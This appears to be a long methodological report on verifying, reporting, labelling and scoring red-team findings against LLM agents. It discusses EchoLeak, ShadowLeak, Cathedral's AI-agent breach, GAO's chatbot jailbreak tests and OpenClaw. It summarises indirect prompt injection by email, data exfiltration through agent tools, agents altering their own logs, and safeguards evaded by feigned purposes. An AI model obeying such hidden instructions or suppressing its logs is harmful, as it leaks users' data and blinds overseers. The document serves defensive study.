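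Where a hash is kept affects which edits it can reveal. In the secret-code test, the software stores a hash beside each saved state of its task queue and checks it at every reading. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* claims only that this detects accidental damage, or an edit by someone who did not also update the hash. Anyone who can change both files can hide an edit. The retailer's team could prevent this by sending the hashes to the auditor, or to a timestamping service, on the day of the test. Any later change to the transcripts would then cause a mismatch.

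A target agent with access to files could delete or rewrite the log of its own actions, especially if an attacker tells it to. OWASP AI Exchange therefore advises testers to verify that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter logs. A separate program that the agent can't reach should write the logs.

Hashes can't reveal trials that the team left out. Suppose the retailer's agent leaks in 7% of runs. A single batch of 50 runs would produce 7 or more leaks about 6% of the time. A red team that ran ten batches would have a 45% chance of getting at least one such batch, and could publish that batch alone with valid hashes. The engineers could mislead people in the same way after a repair. If the agent still leaked in 3% of runs, five batches would give them a 71% chance of at least one with no leaks.

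A plan fixed in advance makes this harder. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve their experiments before they start testing the model. For the retailer, the plan would state the email, the number of trials, the judge, how the team treats server errors and when it stops. The team could send the auditor a hash of the plan before the first trial and reveal the plan afterwards.

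Red teamers can't plan everything in advance, because they learn from each reply and change their attack. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best from a model face a similar problem, and NAAIMES tells them to do this on one set of tasks and report results from another. A red team can likewise explore freely, choose its best email, write the plan, and then run 50 new trials. The exploratory runs stay in the log under their own label and don't count towards the rate.

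A dishonest team could still rehearse in secret, or register several plans and reveal only one. The best check is records the team doesn't control, such as the retailer's mail server log of incoming messages and the model provider's count of requests for billing. If the report describes 50 trials and 11 earlier wordings, but the mail server received 500 attack emails that week, the auditor knows to ask about the rest.

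## Case reports: findings that outsiders confirmed, disputed or could not check

Most people who hear about a red-team finding never receive the logs. They must decide whether to believe it based on a news article, a vendor statement and sometimes a paper. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show that such material is much more useful for judging some findings than others.

### EchoLeak: confirmed, fixed and gone

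According to Willison, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail and documents. The researchers claimed an outsider could steal a company's data by sending it an email. They named the attack EchoLeak and published it in June.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the attack on Copilot into four parts. The attacker's email contained instructions, Copilot had access to the organisation's other content, the model followed instructions in text it had retrieved, and the system could send a request to an outside address. Copilot put private data into that request, where the attacker could read it, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

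Microsoft confirmed the flaw and thanked the researchers, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. It rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, SecurityWeek reported. The confirmation is strong evidence because Microsoft could inspect the system and had a commercial reason to deny the problem. Microsoft also said it knew of no attacks on customers. That claim benefits Microsoft, and outsiders could not check it without the company's internal records.

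Later references to EchoLeak rely mostly on Microsoft's word, so they add less support than their number suggests. Microsoft itself issued the flaw's number in the international CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711. The US government's vulnerability database gave the flaw a lower severity score than Microsoft did but did not dispute that it existed. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic paper on the case, cites Aim's account and Microsoft's advisory.

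Nobody outside Microsoft can re-run the original EchoLeak attack. A researcher can install an old version of ordinary software and try again, but the vulnerability database GCVE tags EchoLeak as affecting an "exclusively hosted service", which means Copilot's customers never had a copy. Sending the same email today would test the repaired system. An outsider could build a similar assistant and attack that, but a success would show only that the design is dangerous, not that Copilot leaked in early 2025. Microsoft could let an auditor test the old system if it kept a copy.

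Similar flaws make Aim's claim more believable. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product. The flaw was discovered in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. That attack also started with an email and put private data in a web address, but the victim had to click a link. Willison had already seen attacks of this kind in a dozen products.

### Cathedral: one break-in, two accounts

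In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Cathedral and Anthropic agree that the break-in happened but dispute most of the surrounding details. The AI was the attacker, so the case doesn't show how well Claude resists attacks.

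The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Post's reporting, gives both companies' accounts. Cathedral said it had reached data including meeting notes, salaries, job offers and internal messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which contained some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic closed the route they had used and informed federal officials.

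Other claims rest on one side's word. The last column of the table lists records that could settle them.

| Claim | Who makes it | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral | The agents' timestamped logs |
| Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software | Anthropic | The same logs, and Anthropic's traffic records |
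| The researchers did not reach model weights, AI code or customers' conversations with Claude | Anthropic | Access logs from the systems that hold them |
| Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it | Anthropic | The times of the alert and of Cathedral's message |
| Cathedral kept its access to data to a minimum | Cathedral | A list of every record the agents opened |
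| Cathedral broke the bounty programme's rules and did not disclose everything it did | Anthropic | The rules in force that day, and the same list |

The first two claims can both be true if Cathedral started counting when it turned to the outside software, because its 12 hours would then exclude the days of failed attempts. A red team would mislead readers in the same way if it reported its success rate without counting the earlier wordings that failed.

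Cathedral's draft presented the break-in as a warning that ordinary business software could endanger America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security. The Post asked Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, to review the report. He thought that the researchers had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, although connected third-party software is a hard problem for everyone. Stamos reviewed the report but did not repeat the test, so his opinion supports the view that the flaw was serious but cannot settle the claims in the table.

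Both companies had something to gain. Cathedral sells AI security tools to businesses and the US government, and an alarming report advertises them well. Its founders came from DOGE, the government cost-cutting office that Elon Musk once led, and *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) drew attention to that link. Musk's company SpaceX makes Grok, a competitor of Claude. Anthropic would prefer customers to think that the intruders got little. The break-in is beyond reasonable doubt because Anthropic admitted it against its own interest. Its importance for national security is harder to judge, since that depends partly on what the messages about new models contained, and publishing them could cause some of the harm that Cathedral warned about.

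### The GAO tests: results without a recipe

*Artificial Intelligence*, a report that the US Congress's audit office, GAO, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators needed less than 12 hours with each chatbot to obtain information that GAO considered usable for planning an attack. Two tests concerned explosives and two the electrical grid. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or by removing text, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but found that the chatbots could assemble it into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months.

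Brinsa (2026) describes the method in more detail in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four systems, and then improvised in response to each reply. They had decided beforehand to stop when a system produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

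GAO's strongest evidence comes from checking the chatbots' plans against the real world. Investigators consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited places that the chatbots had suggested. They found mistakes, including a plan that had roads in the wrong place (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). They did not check every step, for reasons of safety and time.

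GAO withheld the techniques, specific results and model details to avoid helping attackers, and it labelled the systems A to D without revealing which was which. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Anthropic still told GAO that it could not verify them, though it did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models.

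OpenAI reviewed the ChatGPT material and, according to Brinsa, judged that 3 of 325 responses (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. This does not contradict GAO's finding, because OpenAI counted individual responses and GAO counted whole conversations. An attacker may need only a few bad answers among hundreds. OpenAI was also assessing its own product against its own policy.

GAO tested each system only once, so nobody can work out a success rate for any of them or rank them. All four campaigns succeeded, so campaigns like these probably work more often than not. If each had an even chance of success, all four would succeed only about 6% of the time ($0.5^4 \approx 0.06$). But if they work on nearly every chatbot, a buyer learns very little from another success about which one is safer.

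### Who could check a dangerous finding

A tester with special access, such as a government research team, could run GAO's campaign fifty times and publish the number of successes while keeping the method and transcripts secret. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude at several stages of development, and to the classifier it uses to find jailbreaks.

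The vendor still decides what such a team can see. Repeating GAO's tests faithfully would also require the models from spring 2026, which only the companies can supply.

Government research isn't free of interests either. GAO has no security product to sell, but Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, was already planning hearings on AI risks when it came out. Her plans are a good reason to look for details that weaken the headline finding. GAO published some, including that the information was not new and that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user.

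Suppose the retailer hires an outside company to confirm the leak, and the same company hopes to sell the retailer the repair. The retailer could reduce this conflict of interest by paying a fixed fee whatever the result, and by agreeing before the test that the company may publish its count of leaks even if it is zero. The company should also run the attack itself, because an expert who has only read the first team's report can judge whether the report makes sense, but not whether the agent leaks.

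### Where a report goes

Reporting systems can prevent some of these arguments. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for AI flaws and rules of engagement for researchers, to make flaws easier to submit, reproduce and sort. It also calls for vendors to accept a broad range of reports and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and for a shared system that passes reports to everyone affected. A shared system matters when many products contain the same model. If the retailer's leak comes from the way the underlying model treats email, other retailers may have the same leak, and a report to one company will not reach them.

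The Cathedral dispute shows why rules and report forms should be used together. If a form had required a list of every system the researchers entered, Anthropic and Cathedral could have used it to check the complaint that Cathedral had left things out. The form would not have prevented their disagreement about national security.

Many reports go through a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders for flaws they find within set limits. OpenAI runs two. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, the safety programme takes reports of misuse and harm that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, and a separate programme handles security vulnerabilities. OpenAI may move a report between them.

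The safety programme's minimum for hijacked agents, success in at least 50% of tries, measures how reliable an attack is. An earlier OpenAI programme, the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), measured breadth by requiring researchers to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical dangers. A prompt that worked 90% of the time on each question, independently, would get through all ten in one pass only 35% of the time.

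### The retailer's leak against a 50% minimum

If the retailer's agent were an OpenAI product, the attack would fall short of the minimum success rate, and bad luck could not explain the shortfall. An attack that worked half the time would succeed 7 or fewer times in only about one in ten million tests of 50 attempts each.

The verdict depends on what the team counts as a try. A single email fails the 50% test, but a batch of five passes because it has a 53% chance of producing at least one leak. A vendor might object that a batch gives its filters five chances to detect the attack, so the team would have to test real batches instead of relying on the retry formula. A bounty rule that sets a percentage should therefore define what counts as a try.

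When an attack's success rate is close to the required minimum, chance often decides whether the vendor accepts it. If a vendor's engineer tries an attack ten times and accepts it after five or more successes, an attack that works half the time will be rejected 38% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time will be accepted 37% of the time. To leave little doubt, a researcher needs about 32 successes in 50 tries, which puts the whole 95% confidence interval above 50%.

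Vendors have good reasons to set a minimum success rate. A bounty attracts people who saw something odd once, and some of them will have mistaken an invented answer for a leak. If an attack works 50% of the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 1% of the time, the engineer would need 299 tries for a 95% chance. A company with thousands of reports cannot do that for each one, and time spent on doubtful reports delays the repair of known flaws.

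A low success rate per attempt can still cause a lot of harm when an attacker can try many targets. If 1,000 shops use the same agent, an attacker can send one email to each without knowing which shops will leak. A 14% leak rate would expose about 140 orders, and even a 1% rate would expose about ten.

A vendor could keep the 50% rule for deciding which findings its engineers try to reproduce by hand, and accept reports of rarer failures if the researcher supplies complete logs and proof that the leaked data are real.

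The red team may also have a fault to report that is easier to reproduce. If the agent's order search returns any customer's order to anyone who asks, that weakness is present in every run, even though only some runs leak an order. The team could report the missing permission check as an ordinary security vulnerability and use the seven leaks to show that an outsider can exploit it. An engineer could confirm the fault by calling the search tool once, without any email or language model.

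### The cases nobody hears about

These three cases became public because someone found a failure and wanted to publish it, and journalists thought it worth reporting. EchoLeak's weakness has appeared in a dozen products, so it is common enough to worry about, but estimating the share of AI products that have it would also require counting the products that researchers attacked without success.

Rejected reports are also missing from the public record. The retailer's 14% leak might fail a bounty programme's first check, and a researcher whose report a vendor turns down may not spend another month arguing for it. If vendors mostly confirm attacks that work reliably, the public record will make AI failures look more repeatable than they are.

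Some attacks may leave nothing for the victim to report. In ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes, a hidden instruction in an email caused ChatGPT's research agent to send private mail to an attacker's address. The request came from the service's own servers, so there might have been no trace of it in the victim's browser or on their company network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The case is not evidence that anyone used the attack on real victims.

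The published cases also cannot show how often red-team findings are false, because findings that turn out to be false are seldom written up. Bounty programmes have the missing numbers and could publish how many reports they received in a year, how many they reproduced, and how many they rejected only because the attack did not work often enough.

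## Framework documents: how findings are mapped and what a mapping shows

Readers could compare those numbers across bounty programmes only if the programmes published them and sorted their reports into the same categories. Several organisations publish frameworks with common categories for attacks, weaknesses, risks or controls. Mapping a finding means assigning it to an entry in one of these frameworks. For instance, the retailer's red team might map its leak to "prompt injection". Some testing tools add such labels automatically.

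One finding usually needs several labels, because the frameworks classify different things.

| Framework | What an entry describes | What might fit the retailer's leak |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Something an attacker does | Hiding instructions in text that the model reads |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A risk to a product built on a language model, or to an agent | Private data reaching the wrong person |
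| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A type of flaw in software | A missing permission check |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and NIST AI 600-1 | Something an organisation should do about risk | Choosing a response to the leak and following it up |
| EU AI Act | A legal duty of certain companies | Depends on the retailer's role |

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, CWE and an older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems called ATT&CK. ATLAS and ATT&CK group techniques (ways of attacking) under tactics (the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out). A CWE entry describes a type of flaw, whereas a CVE number, like the one Microsoft issued for EchoLeak, identifies one flaw in one product.

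The two OWASP lists cover models in different roles. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the new edition by the security company Invicti, explains that the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application. The agent list, first published in December 2025, covers a model that acts through tools and carries memory between sessions. The retailer's agent searches orders and writes to customers, so its red team needs both lists.

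NIST's framework is voluntary and groups its recommendations under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST AI 600-1 applies it to generative AI. The EU AI Act is law, but many of its duties, such as the adversarial testing required by Article 55, apply only to particular kinds of company.

### From the log to the labels

The red team can start with what it saw in trial 23 and look for the entry that describes each step.

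| What the team observed | Framework | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| The email contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them | ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| | OWASP LLM list | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection |
| The agent's order search returned order 1182 | ATLAS | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools |
| The agent sent the order details out by email | ATLAS | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
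| Customer B's details reached customer A | OWASP LLM list | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| The agent could open any order and send email without approval | OWASP LLM list | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency |
| The order search gives any order to anyone who asks | CWE | CWE-862 Missing Authorization |

The log is enough to support the three ATLAS techniques and the disclosure, but not the CWE weakness. The seven leaks show that the agent obtained another customer's order, which could have several causes. If an engineer calls the order search directly and it doesn't return the order to customer A, CWE-862 is the wrong label and the team needs to look for another cause.

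The labels also suggest different repairs. For exfiltration through an agent's tools, MITRE (2026) lists human approval of the agent's actions, protective filters around the model, and limits on using tools with untrusted data. A filter might lower the retailer's leak rate by an unknown amount, but a permission check in the order search would keep customer B's order from the agent whatever the email said. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth likewise told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not.

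The retailer's managers can map the leak to data privacy and information security, two of the risks in NIST AI 600-1. Choosing a fix and following up on it fall under the framework's Manage function. If the order had belonged to a real customer in the EU, the retailer might also have had to report a breach under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, regardless of how the finding was classified.

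### When two labels fit

OWASP's categories overlap. The retailer's leak meets the definitions of three of them, as summarised by Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming software. Prompt injection means that input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Sensitive information disclosure means that confidential data reaches an unauthorised channel. Excessive agency allows a damaging action to happen, whatever made the model misbehave.

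If a report form accepts only one label, the choice depends on what the report is for. A privacy officer who counts leaks needs LLM02:2026, while the team that sets the agent's permissions needs LLM03:2026. Someone who wants to know how attackers get in would look under LLM01:2026.

Reviewers can settle some disputes by checking the log. SC Media reports that OWASP's entry on vector and embedding weaknesses covers systems in which one customer can infer information about another's documents. Here the saved tool call shows an ordinary order search, so that label does not fit. It would fit if the agent had found the order in a vector store, a database that retrieves text by similarity of meaning.

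Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) mapped a prompt injection attack on an agent called OpenClaw to CWE-77, command injection, and to two ATT&CK techniques for conventional attacks. The CWE-77 label is defensible because the attack made the agent run commands. CWE also has a more specific entry, CWE-1427, for software that fails to neutralise input before putting it into a model's prompt. CWE-1427 is the better choice for the retailer's leak, because an engineer who read "CWE-77" would look for a place where the agent passes text to a command line, and the leak involved no such step.

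A short record lets a later reader check the decision or change it.

| Field | Entry for the retailer's leak |
|---|---|
| Main label | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Evidence | Trial 23: customer B's order 1182 in an email to customer A |
| Reason | The test counted leaks, and the leak is what harms the customer |
| Labels that also fit | LLM01:2026 (how the attack began), LLM03:2026 (why the agent could do it) |
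| Label considered and rejected | LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, because the order came from an ordinary search |
| Mapped by | Name, date, and whether a second person agreed |

### A worked mapping: OpenClaw

MITRE's document on OpenClaw applies this process to four real cases from January and February 2026. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own machines and connect to services such as Slack. In one case (AML.CS0051 in ATLAS), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. OpenClaw read the page and ran a script that planted more instructions in the agent's future system prompts. The attacker could then keep sending the agent commands from a remote server.

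MITRE combined the four cases in a table that lists each technique with the attacker's aim, the vulnerability in OpenClaw, the technique's maturity and the available mitigations. The table gives the same vulnerability for three techniques, Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application, Drive-by Compromise and LLM Prompt Injection: OpenClaw executes instructions that arrive in search results, messages and third-party add-ons. A report with three technique labels may therefore describe a single fault. Labelling a technique correctly also did not always lead to a repair, because MITRE was still investigating mitigations for some other techniques, such as escaping to the host computer.

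The maturity column uses a scale that MITRE added to ATLAS in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort techniques by maturity when they set priorities.

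The OpenClaw table lists most techniques as "demonstrated" and exfiltration through an agent's tools as "realized". These levels describe a technique in general, not a particular finding. If the retailer's team copied "realized" into its report without explanation, a reader might think that criminals had already attacked the retailer. The scale also does not measure frequency, because one real incident is enough for the top level.

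### Labels without a version

Most entries on OWASP's LLM list changed number in August 2026. Four numbers from Respan's conversion table, which goes back to 2023, are examples of the problem this causes.

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
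| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |

The numbers change because each one is also a rank. CWE-862 keeps its meaning when other weaknesses become more common, because CWE numbers only identify weaknesses.

If the retailer's report labels the leak "LLM06" without a year, a reader may not notice any ambiguity, because the 2023 meaning (Sensitive Information Disclosure) and the 2025 meaning (Excessive Agency) both describe the leak well. A reader using the 2026 list would send the report to whoever handles runaway computing costs. Published reports already have this problem. According to Claw Times, an OWASP review of incidents from early 2026 filed a breach of Mexican government systems partly under LLM06, meaning Excessive Agency.

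Even specialists mix editions of the OWASP list. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by two of the list's leaders (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), combines the new names with the old numbers, so its "LLM07" means Hidden Context Exposure, which is LLM08 on the published list. They did the analysis before the list came out. OWASP's website adds to the confusion, because the main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries when DeepStrike (2026) checked it in November.

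A conversion table between framework versions is enough when a category has only been renumbered, but not when its scope has grown. The 2025 category System Prompt Leakage covered the model's standing instructions. Its 2026 successor, Hidden Context Exposure, also covers descriptions of the agent's tools, company policies that the system retrieves, and anything else the application shows the model but not the user. A team that tested only for leaks of the standing instructions in 2025 has tested only part of the 2026 category, so relabeling the result would overstate what was tested.

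ATLAS changes more often. According to AI Era's *MITRE Corporation*, it now has monthly releases and grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 84 by February 2026. MITRE also renames techniques, such as "LLM Plugin Compromise", which is now "AI Agent Tool Invocation". MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes how ATT&CK's April release split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Updating an old Defense Evasion label means rereading the evidence to decide which new tactic applies. In October, MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, so an AI finding that had no good ATT&CK label in the summer may have one now.

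### Linking one framework to another

A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one framework to those of another. The 2025 LLM list had links to other frameworks under each entry. The 2026 edition replaces those links with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks: ATLAS, ATT&CK, CWE, NIST AI 600-1, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, OWASP's agent list, OWASP's data security list, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, and AIVSS, a scoring system for the severity of AI vulnerabilities.

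The appendix is version-pinned, meaning it names the version of each framework it used, so a later change to ATLAS cannot silently change what a link in the appendix means. But the appendix will not include techniques that MITRE adds afterwards, and because releases are monthly, it may soon be missing some.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project also publishes a much larger crosswalk. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU AI Act. A readme from April, which PkgStats reproduces, covered only 41 entries from three lists and still used the 2025 LLM list. Someone with an old copy could easily link the retailer's leak to the wrong controls.

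A crosswalk saves an organisation from reading 25 documents, but it adds another judgement between the evidence and the conclusion. The red team decides that the leak is an instance of Excessive Agency, and the crosswalk's editors have decided which controls address Excessive Agency in general. Even if both are right, the control may not fit this agent. In *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), two researchers independently linked ATT&CK techniques to software supply-chain controls, and a third resolved their 26 disagreements.

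The GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* treats a mapping that misrepresents a compliance duty, for example by citing the wrong article of the EU AI Act, as a reportable security flaw.

### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

The number OWASP gives a risk also affects which findings get attention, since organisations use the ranking to decide what to test and control first. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement alone, but for 2026 OWASP combined a vote with records of real incidents.

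Lambros and Wilson describe the method. About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks. For the second source, the project collected 7,714 incidents from three databases of software vulnerabilities and one of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had usable labels. Language models sorted these incidents into the 20 categories, and a statistical model corrected the counts for the models' known errors. Both results then went onto a common scale, on which $z$ is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

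$$\text{score}_i = 0.75\,z_i^{\text{vote}} + 0.25\,z_i^{\text{incidents}}$$

OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, and it did not want one noisy year of data to overturn that consensus. Three risks, including Unbounded Consumption, had no usable incident rate, so the vote alone determined their ranks. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the edition, but about 29 people voted.

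The vote and the incident data agreed only weakly, with a weighted kappa of 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57). Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but twelfth of 20 in the incident data, with a plausible range of 4th to 18th, so a ranking based on incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten.

OWASP's list, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, explains the low count of prompt injection incidents this way: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is possible, but the count could also be low because attackers seldom use the method. To determine which, OWASP would need to know how many attacks defenders had stopped.

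In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), Lambros gives another explanation. A CVE records a specific flaw in specific versions of a product. In a prompt injection, the model does what it was built to do with text it should not have trusted, and often there is no faulty version to name or patch to issue. Vulnerability databases would then undercount prompt injection even if attacks were common.

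The sorting rule may also contribute, because each language model assigned an incident to only one category. If a model filed a case like the retailer's under Sensitive Information Disclosure, the case did not count toward prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson found that the original classifier put too many incidents into a few categories, including Sensitive Information Disclosure. They corrected for the excess, but correcting wrong labels does not help when an incident belongs in two categories and the rule allows only one.

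The ranks are approximate. Lambros and Wilson ran the calculation 16,000 times with different plausible inputs and could not separate the top two risks or reliably order the last four, which the published list numbers from 7 to 10. A fall in rank also doesn't mean that a risk has shrunk. Improper Output Handling dropped from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the category, and the security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that the risks above it had become more urgent.

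### Whether two analysts choose the same label

Shared labels help only if different people apply them the same way. Researchers have tested this for ATT&CK, usually by having two people label the same reports of real attacks.

A written protocol with worked examples seems to help annotators agree. In *CTI2TTP* (2026), annotators with such a protocol reached a kappa of 0.76 before discussing their differences. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), annotators matched sentences to ATT&CK techniques, then relabelled 981 sentences on which agreement had been low. Their average kappa afterwards was 0.68, and 49 of 114 techniques were still below the project's threshold of 0.7.

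Such averages can hide large differences between two finished reports. *CTI-HAL* (2025) gives an example in which one annotator attached 22 labels to a report and the other 19. One matching method paired only 11 labels from each list, and 8 of those pairs agreed. The study gives the agreement as 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Agreement on 8 of 11 pairs would produce about that value, so the figure probably ignores labels without a counterpart. If the unmatched labels count as disagreements, the two lists overlap by 39% ($2\times 8/(22+19)$).

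*AnnoCTR* (2024) used this stricter comparison on nine documents and found that two annotators' lists of techniques overlapped by 54% on average. The second annotator had trained in a different field, which may have lowered the figure.

Reviewers also disagree when they are only checking labels someone else chose. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two cybersecurity researchers rated whether 147 existing ATT&CK labels were correct, and their weighted kappa was 0.67. A second person's approval of the retailer's labels is therefore useful but not conclusive.

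How precise a CWE label is depends heavily on which organisation assigned it. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) audited the labels in the US government's vulnerability database. The share that exactly matched the audit's judgement varied by about 70 percentage points between assigning organisations. Most of this variation was in the labels' precision, and the share that contradicted the evidence was low for every organisation. Exact matches were most common for flaws in PHP programs (66%), which are often familiar web vulnerabilities, and least common for Rust (32%), where flaws more often fall between categories. AI findings may resemble the Rust cases, because many of the categories for them are new and overlap.

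Some differences come from the rules rather than mistakes. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the same database uses only a subset of CWE, so its analysts sometimes cannot choose an entry as specific as the one a software company chose. One organisation told the researchers that even vulnerabilities with identical descriptions may get different CWE labels.

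These studies used reports of conventional attacks and software flaws. Lambros and Wilson's data offer some evidence about AI incidents, although they compare language models with a human reviewer rather than one analyst with another. The models were right 93% of the time when they chose Prompt Injection, but 13% of the time when they chose Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. The models also had trouble separating attacks that override hidden instructions from attacks that expose them, because attackers often do both.

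On a separate set of 46 incidents involving agents, the models reproduced only 26% of the labels. This is a poor result for anyone who wants to label findings about agents automatically, though Lambros and Wilson present it as modest corroboration. A team that relies on a tool's labels should check a sample by hand, as it would check an automatic judge.

### Coverage and compliance

Mapping is still useful when the labels are imperfect. A shared name lets the retailer search for similar cases and known repairs. A label can also direct a report to the right team, if the team knows what the label means. A list of risks can reveal gaps in testing. For example, a red team that goes through all ten LLM entries may find that it tested only three. Respan recommends naming the product feature that makes each risk possible, and separating risks that testers can reach through a conversation from those,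 such as data poisoning, that require access to the development process.

Problems arise when people treat a filled-in table as evidence of safety. Suppose the retailer's team repairs the agent, gets 50 clean runs with the old email and marks LLM01:2026 as "passed". The team has tested only one wording in one channel, but the category also includes instructions in images and audio, and instructions that stay in the agent's memory for later sessions.

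Defenders have the same problem with ATT&CK. Security teams often colour in a chart of techniques, marking each one they have a rule to detect. One weak rule is enough to mark a technique, just as one failed attack is enough to tick off an OWASP risk. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group, examined 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that their ATT&CK labels alone do not show how deep or good the detection is. In a second study, based on the hacking group Volt Typhoon, it found that high coverage on paper can hide real gaps.

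A mapping to a law or standard proves even less. OWASP is not a regulator, and its lists have no legal force of their own, though Respan notes that auditors and large customers often treat them as a minimum. A crosswalk can point the retailer to an article of the EU AI Act, but a lawyer still has to decide whether the article applies, and an auditor has to check whether the retailer complies.

A more accurate entry in the retailer's table would read "LLM01:2026, indirect injection by email: one wording, 50 runs, no leaks after repair. Images, audio and stored memory: not tested."

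## Severity scores: how they are calculated and how far scorers agree

The label "LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure" applies whether the agent leaks one order or the whole customer database, so security teams also give each finding a severity score to rank it. For conventional software, they mostly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains CVSS, which is now in version 4.0.

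A CVSS base score runs from 0 to 10 and is calculated from the answers to eleven multiple-choice questions. Five concern the attack: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether it needs special conditions, what access the attacker already has, and whether another person has to do something. The other six concern damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of other systems that the attack reaches. The scorer writes the answers as a string called a vector, and a calculator converts it into the score. Scores of 9.0 to 10 are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

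In the retailer's case, anyone on the internet can send the email, without an account and without an employee having to open it. If the scorer also decides that the attack is simple, that it needs no special conditions, and that losing one order at a time is a Low loss of confidentiality, the vector is

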